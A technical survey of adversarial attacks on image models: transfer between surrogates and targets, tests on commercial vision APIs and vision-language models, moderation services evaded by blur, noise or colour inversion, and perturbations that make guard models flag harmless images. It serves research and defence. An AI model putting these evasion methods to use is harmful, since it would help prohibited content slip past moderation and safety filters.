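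The averaged perturbations looked like the photographs' subjects. In an untargeted attack on a picture of a shark, for example, the averaged perturbation showed the outline of a shark with light and dark reversed, which lowers the real shark's contrast. Menn and colleagues showed enlarged versions of the perturbations, without the photographs, to groups of 12 people, who chose from 20 labels. Participants identified the original subject 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% expected from guessing. In targeted attacks, the perturbations tended to add features of the attacker's chosen class instead.

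The shapes also caused most of the drop in accuracy. On four networks that were not used to make the perturbations, average accuracy fell from 81.8% to between 32.2% and 37.0% when the researchers applied only the part of the perturbation inside the subject's outline. It fell to between 60.6% and 69.0% when they applied only the part outside, even though that part covered a larger area.

An ordinary perturbation, computed on one network, still looks like noise, and a network identified the subject from such perturbations no better than chance. Averaging over 270 networks shows what the networks have in common, so the finding is more relevant to transfer than to white-box attacks, which can also exploit the peculiarities of a single network.

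A recognisable perturbation also does not show that people and networks see alike. Adding a faint negative of a shark to a photograph barely affects how a person sees it, yet can change a network's label. The networks may be using a familiar shape but reacting to changes in it that are too weak to matter to a person. If so, both accounts could be correct, and Menn and colleagues do not claim to have ruled out other causes.

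### Success rates between known models

Measured transfer rates vary widely even when researchers know both models. The table combines results on ImageNet networks from Liu and colleagues and from Menn and colleagues, who used a smaller change, with results on handwritten digits from *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2017). The two rates at ε = 0.02 are calculated from average accuracies, assuming that images the networks misclassified before the attack stayed misclassified.

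| Surrogate | Target | Size of change | Goal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | GoogLeNet | 22.5 steps (root mean square) | Any wrong label | 95% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 | 22.8 steps | Any wrong label | 82% |
| GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | 22.6 steps | Any wrong label | 61% |
| ResNet-50 | Four networks, including ResNet-50 | ε = 0.02 (ℓ∞), about 5 steps | Any wrong label | 23% |
| 270 networks | The same four networks | ε = 0.02 (ℓ∞), about 5 steps | Any wrong label | 84% |
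| Digit network trained on 100 images | Digit network trained on the full collection | 10% of pixels | Chosen label | 66% |
| Digit network trained on 100 images | Digit network trained on the full collection | 20% of pixels | Chosen label | 78% |

The high rates in the top rows required heavy noise. A change of 23 steps is nearly three times the 8/255 budget at which people in the bird experiment usually spotted the attack. At about five steps, a single surrogate succeeded only 23% of the time, and even that overstates transfer because one of the four targets was the surrogate itself. Averaging over 270 surrogates raised the rate to 84% without increasing the budget. Few attackers would assemble 270 networks, though all of these came from one public library. That library probably also contained models closely related to the four targets.

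In Liu and colleagues' tests, the attack that fooled its surrogate more reliably did not transfer better. Their optimised attack fooled its surrogate every time and other networks about 80% of the time, averaged over all 20 pairs. A one-step attack of the same size failed on its surrogate for 1–5% of images but fooled other networks about 82% of the time. The difference is small for tests on 100 images, but it is consistent with the concern about overfitting to the surrogate.

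### Transferring a chosen label

Liu and colleagues found that targeted attacks computed in the usual way often made a second network misclassify the image, but almost never as the class the attacker had chosen. When they computed the attacks on an ensemble of surrogate models, a large proportion of the targeted images transferred with the chosen label, which nobody had achieved on ImageNet before.

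The gap between untargeted and targeted transfer makes sense with 1,000 classes. For an untargeted attack to transfer, the correct label's region only has to end in roughly the same place in both networks. A targeted attack also needs both networks to have the same class on the other side of that boundary.

The gap was smaller on handwritten digits, where there are only nine wrong labels. Hosseini and colleagues achieved targeted success rates of 66% and 78% without querying the target, although untargeted attacks still did better. They trained their surrogate on only 100 labelled digits and used another 50 to check it. But the larger budget allows changes to 20% of the pixels, or about 157 of 784. In the digit experiment by Papernot and colleagues, people often misread digits with more than 112 changed pixels, so people might also misread some of the digits counted as successes at the larger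 budget.

These targeted results date from 2016 and 2017. Researchers have since developed many of the remedies for overfitting, so current attacks would probably do better.

### When the surrogate and target do not match

Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, first tried to attack commercial models but did not know what data, architecture or balance of classes to use for a surrogate. Earlier tests had mostly avoided this problem by using the same ones for the surrogate and the target. DUMB stands for dataset source, model architecture and balance, and the study varied all three.

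The researchers collected images for three two-way tasks: bicycles or motorcycles, cats or dogs, and men or women. For each task they built two collections of 10,000 images, one from Bing and one from Google. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each collection, with the first class making up 50%, 40%, 30% or 20% of the training images, which gave 72 models. They attacked each model and tested the resulting images on every other model for the same task. They ran 12,960 tests, including tests of simple edits such as blurring.

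Architecture made the most difference. The attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, and nearly failed when they did not. The best attack was TI-FGSM, which aims to make a perturbation work even if the image shifts slightly. When the task was to tell men from women, it succeeded almost every time in four of the eight combinations of matching and mismatched conditions. Alecci and colleagues had tuned every attack to be as strong as possible while keeping an average structural similarity of at least 0.4, so the failures occurred even though the attacks were allowed to damage the images visibly.

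Simple edits, made without a surrogate, beat the computed attacks in 261 of 1,008 comparisons, mostly where the surrogate and target had different architectures. The edits were not very effective, but an attacker with a poor surrogate may gain little by computing an attack instead.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liu and colleagues, whose attacks transferred between three ResNets no better than between a ResNet and a VGG network. This is possibly because Alecci and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks, so models with the same architecture probably started from the same published parameters. If so, their study measured the combined effect of shared architecture and shared starting parameters. An attacker could still benefit from shared starting parameters, since many companies also build on published models. Earlier work had favoured simple architectures as surrogates, but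 Alecci and colleagues found that no architecture was best overall.

#### Class balance and data source

When one class made up only 20% of the target's training images, attacks easily made the model mistake that class for the other, whatever the balance of the surrogate's data. Making it mistake the more common class for the rarer one was very difficult. This may be because a model trained on few examples of a class already tends to predict the other. In moderation, prohibited images are usually the rarer class, so a filter trained on unbalanced data could be most vulnerable to attacks that make prohibited images pass as permitted ones.

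Attacks also transferred better on the task where the models scored lowest. The models scored 0.82 to 0.95 at telling men from women, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and at least 0.96 on bicycles and motorcycles, where attacks transferred poorly. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern suggests that results on an easy task may not hold for a difficult one.

The evidence on data source is weaker than the study's conclusion suggests. Alecci and colleagues compared attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The surrogate and target data differ in both cases, so the comparison shows whether the direction matters, not how much success the attacker loses by using different data. They report a statistically significant difference for cats and dogs, although they describe those two curves as almost overlapping, but no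 significant difference for men and women, where the curves visibly differ. Bing and Google also search the same web, so the collections were probably more alike than those of two unrelated companies.

### Adversarial training against transferred images

A deployed model may also have had adversarial training. Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025), in *DUMB and DUMBer*, repeated the experiment with ordinary training and nine defensive methods, giving 240 target models for each task and nearly 130,000 tests. For each defence they calculated

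mitigation = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

where S₀ is the attack's success rate against the undefended model and S₁ its rate against the defended one. A value of 100% means that the defence stopped the attack completely. A negative value means that it made the model more vulnerable.

The best method, which created new attacks during training and gradually strengthened them, reached 96.69% on bicycles and motorcycles. But mitigation was negative in 20.53% of all tests. Marchiori and colleagues report each of the eight combinations' share of these failures, but some combinations had many more tests than others. The last column below corrects for this, using the numbers of models in the study and assuming that the overall 20.53% applies to the same tests.

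| Data source | Architecture | Class balance | Share of tests | Share of failures | Estimated failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Same | 4.2% | 1.61% | 8% |
| Same | Same | Different | 12.5% | 7.45% | 12% |
| Same | Different | Same | 8.3% | 10.84% | 27% |
| Same | Different | Different | 25.0% | 32.00% | 26% |
| Different | Same | Same | 4.2% | 2.17% | 11% |
| Different | Same | Different | 12.5% | 7.44% | 12% |
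| Different | Different | Same | 8.3% | 9.79% | 24% |
| Different | Different | Different | 25.0% | 28.70% | 24% |

The failure rate is 8–12% when the architectures match and 24–27% when they differ. The other two conditions hardly change it. Combinations in which several things differ contain more tests, which is the main reason the paper's figures seem to show failures concentrated there.

Most of these failures matter little in practice, because 72.53% of them involve attacks that succeeded less than about 20% of the time without the defence. If a defence raises an attack's success rate from 2% to 3%, mitigation is −50%, although only one more image in 100 fools the classifier. Against attacks that succeeded more than 60% of the time without the defence, failures were rare and averaged less than 5%.

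Eight of the nine methods also left clean accuracy almost unchanged, whereas Bunzel's comparison found losses. These methods are milder, though, because only a fifth of the training images were adversarial and most methods prepared those in advance. Even where all three conditions matched, the attacker computed the image on the undefended version of the model. The results therefore show how well the defences resist transferred images and cannot replace an adaptive test with full access.

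Alecci and colleagues described their tasks as somewhat toy-like. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the framework to a real security problem, the detection of forged images, and again tests adversarial training against transferred attacks.

### Why tests on one public dataset overstate transfer

The usual laboratory test uses two networks trained on ImageNet and attacks ImageNet photographs. If shared features cause transfer, this is close to the best case for the attacker, because both networks have learned from the same photographs, including any hidden patterns in them, and sort images into the same 1,000 classes. A company's model will have learned from other images and may use quite different labels.

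The networks are often similar in design as well. All five networks that Liu and colleagues studied were convolutional, which means they process images through small local filters. Marchiori and colleagues cite research showing that testing only on such networks tends to overestimate transfer to other designs.

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* (2022) tested how well attacks built on ImageNet networks transfer to models trained on other datasets. It used four surrogate networks and an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255. Under the basic version of the attack, the targets' accuracy was 29% on bird species, 37% on aircraft models and 46% on car models, but 86% on house numbers.

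Attacks can transfer between models trained on different data, but the results vary too much between collections to support a single estimate of how much different data weakens an attack. Similarity to ImageNet does not explain all the results. Accuracy remained at 69% on STL-10, even though its pictures come from ImageNet. STL-10 has ten broad classes, whereas telling similar birds apart may depend on finer detail, which a perturbation can disrupt more easily.

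Some common test conditions lower the measured rate of transfer instead of raising it. Liu and colleagues used only photographs that all five networks had classified correctly, and such photographs are probably harder than average to attack. The shared dataset is still the greater concern, because it affects what the test is meant to measure.

### Applying a laboratory rate to an unknown system

Alecci and colleagues point out that an attacker facing an unknown system does not know which of the eight combinations applies. A success rate of 80% between two ImageNet networks cannot be assumed for that system, which may also still be vulnerable to a better surrogate if attacks from one surrogate almost never succeed. Comparisons between attacks seem to carry over better than the success rates themselves. TI-FGSM was the most effective attack in both DUMB studies, while two other gradient attacks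 succeeded less than 5% of the time in 24% of the later study's tests.

How much a low transfer rate protects a system depends on what the attacker needs. If the rate is 20%, someone with one particular image and one attempt will usually fail. A spammer who can post ten different images and needs only one to get through would have an 89% chance of success if the outcomes were independent. They may not be, because the same mismatch between the surrogate and target models could make all ten fail.

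Attacks can transfer to commercial services. Liu and colleagues fooled one without knowing its training data or labels. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) instead tested current moderation services with simple edits that need no surrogate model, noting that attackers may not have a well-matched one.

Even an accurate success rate would not measure risk, because it leaves out how often anyone would attempt the attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) argues that many such threats do not justify the cost of a robust model, either because an attack is unlikely or because a safeguard outside the model works better. The paper still recommends robust models in some cases, and calls for researchers to develop threat models closer to real use alongside the laboratory ones.

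## Tests on commercial vision services

Companies that sell image recognition usually keep their models, training data and defences private, but researchers can still send adversarial images to a service and record the labels it returns. The success rate they measure depends heavily on which results they count as wrong, because a service often returns several labels at once, from a vocabulary that outsiders don't fully know.

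### Early tests on cloud services

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues showed that images made against a surrogate model could fool classifiers that companies hosted remotely. In 2018, Ilyas and colleagues used one of their query attacks on Google Cloud Vision, which labels the contents of photographs. Hiding a model's parameters was not enough to protect it, though both tests were run on the services as they were eight or more years ago.

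*Transferability of Adversarial Examples to Attack Cloud-based Image Classifier Service* (2020) cites an earlier finding that impulse noise, a cruder change that turns scattered pixels black or white, could also deceive Cloud Vision at an average density of 14.25%.

*StyLess* (2023) reports a much later transfer attack on the same service, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate. An existing method changed the service's top label for 75.6% of the images, and an improved version changed it for 85.2%. These rates are as high as many reported for transfer between two known laboratory models, but counting changed top labels is a lenient test, because a change from "dog" to "mammal" may count as a success even though the answer is still correct.

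### Scoring an answer with several labels

Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) give an example of the difficulty in *Transfer Attacks Revisited*. Amazon's Rekognition service labelled a picture of a baseball "sports" with 91.7% confidence, "sphere" with 86.7% and "baseball" with 78.9%. All three labels were correct, but the expected one ranked below the other two.

To deal with this, they sent clean images to each service and listed the acceptable labels for each class by hand. They also ignored labels with confidence scores below 50% for Amazon and Google and below 10% for Alibaba and Baidu, which give many labels low scores. They counted an attack as causing a misclassification only if no acceptable label remained above the service's threshold.

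The study covered two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and telling men from women. For each task, the researchers made 36,000 adversarial images, 200 for each of 180 combinations of surrogate, training method and attack. The table shows average rates for the attacks made on ResNet surrogates. The second column counts answers that included the surrogate's wrong label. Google did not offer gender classification.

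| Service | No acceptable label left | Surrogate's wrong label present | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 23.2% | 10.0% | – | – |
| Baidu Cloud | 19.3% | 2.9% | 6.9% | 11.7% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 7.1% | 3.8% | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Alibaba Cloud | 6.4% | 9.7% | 8.2% | 4.9% |

An attacker who chose a setting at random could expect these rates, so a skilled attacker would do better. But the rates are calculated over every image sent, including any that the service would have misread without an attack, so they may overstate the attack's effect. Mao and colleagues warn against using the figures to rank the companies, because the classes, thresholds and lists of acceptable labels all affect them. The services had similar accuracy on clean images, so accuracy was a poor guide to how well they resisted attack.

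The 23.2% figure is lower than the 85.2% in *StyLess* partly because the scoring rules differ and partly because it is an average over both weak and strong attacks. The service may also have changed between the two studies. Neither figure is a general success rate for transfer attacks on Google's service.

### Which laboratory findings failed

As in an earlier laboratory study, single-step attacks transferred better than iterative ones. On the object task, the misclassification rate for FGSM was about seven percentage points higher than for PGD and 12 points higher than for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The last difference arises partly because the Carlini and Wagner attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works.

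Other laboratory findings did not hold for the commercial services. One study had concluded that attacks made on VGG networks transfer well, while those made on other designs rarely transfer outside their own family. Mao and colleagues found no design that was best against the services. Laboratory work had also suggested raising κ, the margin by which the Carlini and Wagner attack pushes the wrong label's raw score above the others, to improve transfer, but a large κ often made no difference against the services. The gap between the surrogate's probabilities predicted transfer better.

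Earlier work had found that simpler surrogates produced attacks that transferred better. Mao and colleagues found that against the commercial services, a surrogate of medium depth could outperform both shallower and deeper ones. This only weakly contradicts the earlier result, because the earlier study defined complexity by how much a network's loss varies, while Mao and colleagues used the number of layers and parameters. In their regression on the object task, depth had almost no effect. Differences between the services explained about 65% of the variation in misclassification rates. Adding the way the surrogate was trained raised this by only one percentage point, while adding the choice of attack raised it to 90%.

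In the laboratory, a larger ℓ∞ budget had greatly improved transfer, but on the commercial services the ℓ2 size of the perturbation mattered far more than its ℓ∞ size. A perturbation that changed a few pixel values by a large amount could have a large ℓ∞ size and still transfer poorly.

The other concerns targeted attacks, which Liu and colleagues had found almost never transfer when computed in the usual way. On the services, the surrogate's wrong label appeared in 2.9% to 10.0% of answers. But an answer could contain both the correct and the wrong label, and the "target" was whichever wrong label the surrogate had given, even if the attack had not aimed for it. Getting one particular label from a long list is therefore harder than these rates suggest.

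### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in text, so an attacker can try to make it describe a completely different picture. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, attacked eight commercial models this way. They made the images without querying those models. They used three public versions of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, as surrogates.

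Earlier attacks of this kind adjusted the whole image until the surrogates represented it much like the target. The new attack compares random crops instead, which adds recognisable details of the target to the perturbation. Matching the whole image produced the closest match to the target on the surrogates but transferred worst, another case of a perturbation that fits its surrogates too closely. Using one surrogate instead of three reduced success by about 40%.

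The researchers scored the answers in two ways. In the first, the commercial model described both the attacked image and the target picture, and the attack counted as a success if an automated comparison gave the two descriptions a similarity above 0.3. In the second, people listed several keywords for each target picture, and GPT-4o judged how many of them matched the model's description of the attacked image. The researchers checked 20% of these judgements by hand. The table gives the results for 100 photographs at an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255.

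| Model | Similarity above 0.3 | At least a quarter of keywords | At least half | All keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 95% | 82% | 53% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 82% | 54% | 13% |
| o1 | 94% | 83% | 67% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78% | 75% | 53% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 81% | 78% | 59% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 29% | 31% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 37% | 30% | 16% | 3% |
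| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking mode | 35% | 30% | 20% | 6% |

The paper's title reports a success rate above 90%, which the attack reached only on the three OpenAI models and only under the more lenient score. Each model rarely gave a complete description of the target. Models that reason before answering were no more resistant than the others, possibly because they reason in text and use the same image-processing component as their non-reasoning counterparts.

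The attack also succeeded less often with a smaller perturbation budget. At 8/255, the success rate by the first score was 82% on GPT-4o, 46% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 4/255, it was 26%, 11% and 1%. Li and colleagues measured visibility only with pixel norms, but volunteers in the bird experiment usually spotted changes of 8/255. The models sometimes reacted to the noise. When older attacks failed, 6% to 76% of the answers, depending on the attack and the model, were vague or described the image with words like "blurry" or "abstract". A service could treat such answers as a warning of a possible attack.

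All eight models date from 2024 or early 2025, and newer ones have replaced them as their makers' leading models, so the rates may not apply to current models. Older models can remain in use inside other products, however. For example, OpenAI says its image-moderation service is built on GPT-4o, one of the models the attack fooled most often.

### The 2026 audit of moderation services

In July 2026, Alecci and colleagues tested that service, called omni-moderation, together with Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud SafeSearch. Their audit, *Old Tricks, New Models*, made about 600,000 queries and used no optimisation. It applied seven ordinary edits: two kinds of blur, two kinds of noise, greyscale, inverted colours, and swapped red, green and blue channels.

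To compare the services, the researchers took a random sample of 1,000 images from a collection for training pornography detectors. They ran the unedited images through each service and counted only those it flagged. An edit succeeded if the service passed the edited version. OpenAI's service returns a yes-or-no decision. For Amazon, the researchers treated any moderation label as a flag, and for Google they required a rating of "likely" or "very likely" in at least one category.

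Enough noise or blur will destroy any picture, so for those edits the researchers used the strongest tested version of each image that stayed above a minimum similarity to the original. They measured similarity with MS-SSIM, on which identical images score 1. The image counts in brackets below are calculated from the published rates.

| Edit | Amazon | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged before editing | 962 | 985 | 912 |
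| Inverted colours | 43.97% (423) | 6.29% (62) | 8.11% (74) |
| Greyscale | 1.77% (17) | 1.12% (11) | 4.17% (38) |
| Swapped colour channels | 3.12% (30) | 0.81% (8) | 1.32% (12) |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, MS-SSIM at least 0.6 | 45.53% (438) | 31.68% (312) | 30.37% (277) |

Amazon's service failed to flag far more inverted images than the other two, even though a single label of any kind counted as a flag. Removing or rearranging the colours had little effect on its results, so a simple dependence on skin colour does not explain the failures. Inversion also swaps light and dark, which may matter more. An operator could also check a negative of every upload, but this would require a second query and probably cause some extra false alarms.

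#### Other kinds of prohibited content

The researchers tested OpenAI's service, which is free to use, on two more collections. The first was the sexual, violent and self-harm categories of UnsafeBench, a set of images for testing safety filters. The second was Hateful Memes, a set of pictures with text on them, whose meaning often depends on the text and picture together.

| | Pornography sample | UnsafeBench | Hateful Memes |
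|---|---|---|---|
| Images flagged before editing | 912 of 1,000 | 704 of 3,010 | 1,337 of 11,605 |
| Passed after inversion | 8.11% | 34.66% | 21.47% |
| Passed after conversion to greyscale | 4.17% | 16.34% | 13.61% |
| Passed after swapping channels | 1.32% | 16.90% | 14.14% |

Alecci and colleagues conclude that robustness depends on the type of content. Within UnsafeBench, self-harm images were the most likely to pass after editing, and violent images were generally the least likely. But before editing, the service had flagged 91% of the pornography sample and only 23% of the UnsafeBench images. If many of the flagged UnsafeBench images were borderline cases, small changes would get them past the service more easily, regardless of their content.

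The meme test also provides little evidence of how well the service recognises hateful combinations of words and pictures. According to OpenAI's documentation, the service checks for hate and harassment only in text inputs, and the researchers submitted each meme as an image. The service presumably flagged memes for other reasons, such as violence.

#### Similarity scores and real platforms

No panel of people judged the edited images. The researchers say the content stayed recognisable, which is plausible for a greyscale picture or a negative, but an MS-SSIM score of 0.6 does not establish it for noisy images. The measure can also give recognisable images too low a score. A negative reverses light and dark, so its SSIM score in a detailed area is close to −1, even though most people could still make out the picture. The similarity limit did not apply to inversion or the other two fixed edits.

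The audit also tested the services without the rest of a platform's moderation system, which may compare uploads with known prohibited images, act on user complaints or send uncertain cases to a reviewer. The proportion of edited images that would reach the public could therefore be much lower than these rates. The researchers recommend using such services as one of several layers of moderation.

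The audit cannot show whether moderation services built on large general-purpose models are more robust than older ones. Amazon and Google disclose too little about their models to classify them, and OpenAI's service let through the fewest images with salt-and-pepper noise but the most in greyscale. The audit does show that an unoptimised edit can get roughly a third to almost half of flagged pornographic images past each of three current services. Neither monitoring for long runs of queries nor hiding the model would stop someone who submits one edited picture.

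### Getting harmless images flagged

An attacker may instead want harmless images to be flagged as harmful. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on guard models, which screen a user's image and text before another model answers. The attacker alters harmless pictures and posts them publicly. When people download one and use it in an ordinary request, such as asking for help editing it, the service rejects the request as a violation of its rules.

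The attacker doesn't know what request will accompany the picture. An older method optimised each image against a fixed set of prompts. On Llama Guard 3 Vision, Meta's open-weight guard model, it succeeded 96.5% of the time with those prompts but only 68.7% with new, realistic requests. The new attack also moves the model's internal representation of the picture towards those of many prohibited images at once, so that the picture itself seems prohibited regardless of the text. This raised the success rate with realistic requests to 82.8%.

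The attack's success rate with realistic requests ranged from 75.6% to 85.9% at a perturbation budget of 16/255, and from 70.4% to 80.6% at 8/255, across four open-weight guard models and two collections of everyday photographs. Attackers could also choose which category a guard model assigned. Llama Guard labelled 80.6% of the harmless pictures as violent crime when the attack targeted that category, and 79.8% as sex-related crime when it targeted that one.

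Achieving these rates requires full access to the guard model. When Shi and colleagues tried images made for one model on another, only 0.7% to 3.7% succeeded. They present this as an advantage for a company that wants to disrupt a competitor without harming its own service. But it also severely limits the attack, because the attacker must know which model the competitor uses and have a copy of it. They did not test any commercial service. A service that runs a public guard model unchanged would be exposed, but the low transfer rates give little reason to expect the same images to work on a private model.

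The paper calls the altered pictures visually indistinguishable from the originals, but it supports this with examples and an automated distance measure, not a test on viewers. Someone who downloads a holiday photograph has little reason to inspect it for noise, so the attack may not need to be invisible. A human reviewer would probably clear a flagged picture of a pet at once. The harm comes from pictures being refused before they are reviewed and from the time reviewers spend on them.

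### What compression and resizing do to a perturbation

Online services often resize or compress an image before a model analyses it. Resizing weakens fine-grained perturbations much more than broad ones. Suppose a service halves an image's width and height by averaging each group of four pixels. If an attack has raised or lowered each pixel's value by eight steps at random, the typical change after averaging is 8/√4, or four steps. If the attack has changed all the values in a block in the same direction, the change is still eight steps.

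JPEG compression removes most small perturbations but can enlarge some. It describes each small block of the image as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually more heavily for the fine ones. If a pattern's strength is rounded to the nearest multiple of 20, a perturbation that raises it from 0 to 6 disappears, because both values round to 0. A perturbation that raises it from 8 to 14 grows from 6 to 20, because 8 rounds to 0 and 14 rounds to 20.

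Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether compression helps the attacker or the defender, largely because they apply it at different points. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (Evans, Jandu and colleagues, 2026) compared compressing CIFAR-100 images before and after an attack. A one-step attack reduced a network's accuracy from 79.26% to 23.38%. Compressing the attacked images raised it to 45.86%, while attacking images that had already been compressed reduced it to 8.46%.

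The paper explains that compression removes detail the classifier relies on, which reduces the correct label's lead and brings the decision boundary closer. The explanation is reasonable, but the size of the effect is doubtful. The comparison appears to give the ordinary attack a budget of 0.03 and the attack on compressed images a budget of 0.06. When the budgets were equal, at four values from 0.02 to 0.08, compressing first lowered accuracy by a further 3.9, 3.3, 1.6 and 0.7 percentage points. The paper describes this gap as growing with the budget, but its figures show it shrinking. In another comparison on the same network, accuracy after a PGD attack was higher on compressed images (4.73%) than on uncompressed ones (0.01%).

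The first order, attack and then compression, applies when a platform compresses uploaded images. An attacker could benefit from the second order, compression and then attack, only by altering an already compressed image that the platform does not alter further, or by gaining access to the platform's own processing.

Compression is a weak defence even when it is applied after the image has been altered, the order that favours the defender. On images that Shi and colleagues had altered to trigger false alarms at 8/255, JPEG compression reduced the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%. Gaussian blur reduced it to 67.0% and simple averaging to 61.4%. The attack was not designed to withstand any of these steps, and attackers who know about a processing step can often allow for it, as Athalye and colleagues did with JPEG.

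Heavier compression can also harm the model it is meant to protect. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three research systems that detect AI-generated pictures. At perturbation budgets of 3/255 or 4/255, the detectors were generally no better than chance at ranking fake images above real ones. Light JPEG compression disturbed the perturbation and slightly improved detection of the attacked images. Stronger compression removed this benefit because it also damaged the evidence that the detectors use.

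Blur can also stop a moderation service from recognising prohibited content. Alecci and colleagues blurred the flagged pornographic images at a range of strengths, without limiting how far the results could differ from the originals. OpenAI's service let through 85.96% of the images at one or more strengths of one kind of blur and 89.14% at one or more strengths of the other, though the strength needed varied by image. An operator who smooths every upload to weaken perturbations therefore has to check that the filter still recognises prohibited content in the smoothed copy.

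## Physical attacks in front of a camera

An attacker who puts a printed picture or a sticker in front of a camera controls only that object, whereas one who uploads an adversarial image controls every pixel until the service compresses or resizes it. The camera's image changes with distance, angle and light, so the physical attack has to work on many images that the attacker never sees.

### What a lens does to a perturbation

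Distance weakens fine patterns more than coarse ones, much as resizing an image does. At three times the distance, each camera pixel covers nine times as much of the printed surface. Changing the viewing angle also squeezes the pattern in one direction and moves its parts to different pixels.

Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and lighting changes the colours again. The camera then adds noise and processes the picture, and this processing differs between cameras. The 2022 survey *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* describes an attack that fooled a classifier when one camera processed the picture, but not when others did.

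*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes two further limits on physical attacks. An attacker can put stickers on a road sign but cannot change the background, whereas a digital attack usually changes the whole image. The camera's sensor may also fail to register a very faint change, so physical perturbations generally have to be more visible than digital ones.

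### Printed photographs

In *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested whether perturbations that were not adapted for a camera still fool a classifier after the image is printed and photographed. They had full access to the classifier, Inception v3. They printed clean and attacked images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, under normal indoor lighting and from roughly straight in front. The table gives the results for an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, with 102 randomly chosen images for each method. The last column shows how many of the attacks that worked on the digital file failed in the photograph.

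| Attack | Accuracy, clean photographs | Accuracy, attacked files | Accuracy, attacked photographs | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (one step) | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Repeated gradient sign steps | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Repeated steps towards the least likely label | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The attack that was most effective on digital files was the least effective once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that repeated steps produce subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing destroy more easily. Choosing only images that had fooled the network with high confidence before printing reduced the share that stopped fooling it afterwards to 5.1% for FGSM, but raised it to 60.0% for repeated gradient sign steps.

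Kurakin and colleagues conclude that an attacker using FGSM at this budget could expect the network to misclassify about two thirds of the photographs. But the network also misclassified a fifth of the clean photographs, so the attack itself lowered accuracy by about 43 percentage points. At a budget of 2/255, it lowered accuracy by 11 points.

A bystander would see a printed photograph with some grain. Most people would probably spot the grain if told to look, since volunteers in the bird experiment usually detected perturbations half as large on a screen. Kurakin and colleagues also showed several prints to a phone app that ran a different model, and the app mislabelled them. This demonstration gives no success rate for transfer.

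### The claim that movement defeats the attack

A car sees a stop sign from many distances as it approaches. *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argued that an altered sign would fool the car only within a small range of those distances. The car would then classify the sign correctly in most video frames and usually make the right decision.

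Lu and colleagues tested YOLO, a detector. Unlike a classifier, which labels a whole picture, a detector finds each object in a scene and draws a box around it. The researchers printed attacked pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. At 0.5 metres, repeated gradient sign steps reduced the detection rate from 65% to 29%. At 1.5 metres, the attack had almost no effect, with detection rates of 27% for attacked signs and 28% for unaltered ones.

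The result at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, leaving few detections for the attack to prevent. Another of their tests had the opposite result. They computed FGSM perturbations on a separate road-sign classifier, which gave coarser patterns, and showed the printed signs to YOLO. Detection fell from 67% to 47% at 0.5 metres and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 metres. The second drop is only from nine signs to two, out of 30, but it suggests that the most effective distance for an attack depends on how coarse the pattern is.

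None of these attacks was designed to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues recognised this and left open whether anyone could build an adversarial object that works under most viewing conditions.

### Optimising over many conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, built such objects with a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). The attacker lists the changes that the image might go through, such as rotation, dimmer light and camera noise, and searches for a perturbation that works well on average across all of them:

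max over x′ of E[ log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ]

Here x is the original, x′ the altered version and y* the label the attacker wants. The transformation t is drawn at random from the list, and E is the average over these draws. The distance d measures how different x and x′ look after the same transformation, in a colour space where equal distances look about equally large to people. The constant λ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. At each step, the attacker draws new transformations, computes the gradient through them and adjusts x′.

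The logarithm favours perturbations that work fairly well from every position over those that work perfectly from only one. Suppose one perturbation gives the target label a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from each side, while another gives it 0.6 from all three positions. The average logarithm is −3.07 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so the search selects the second. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used the same averaging to defeat defences that alter images at random.

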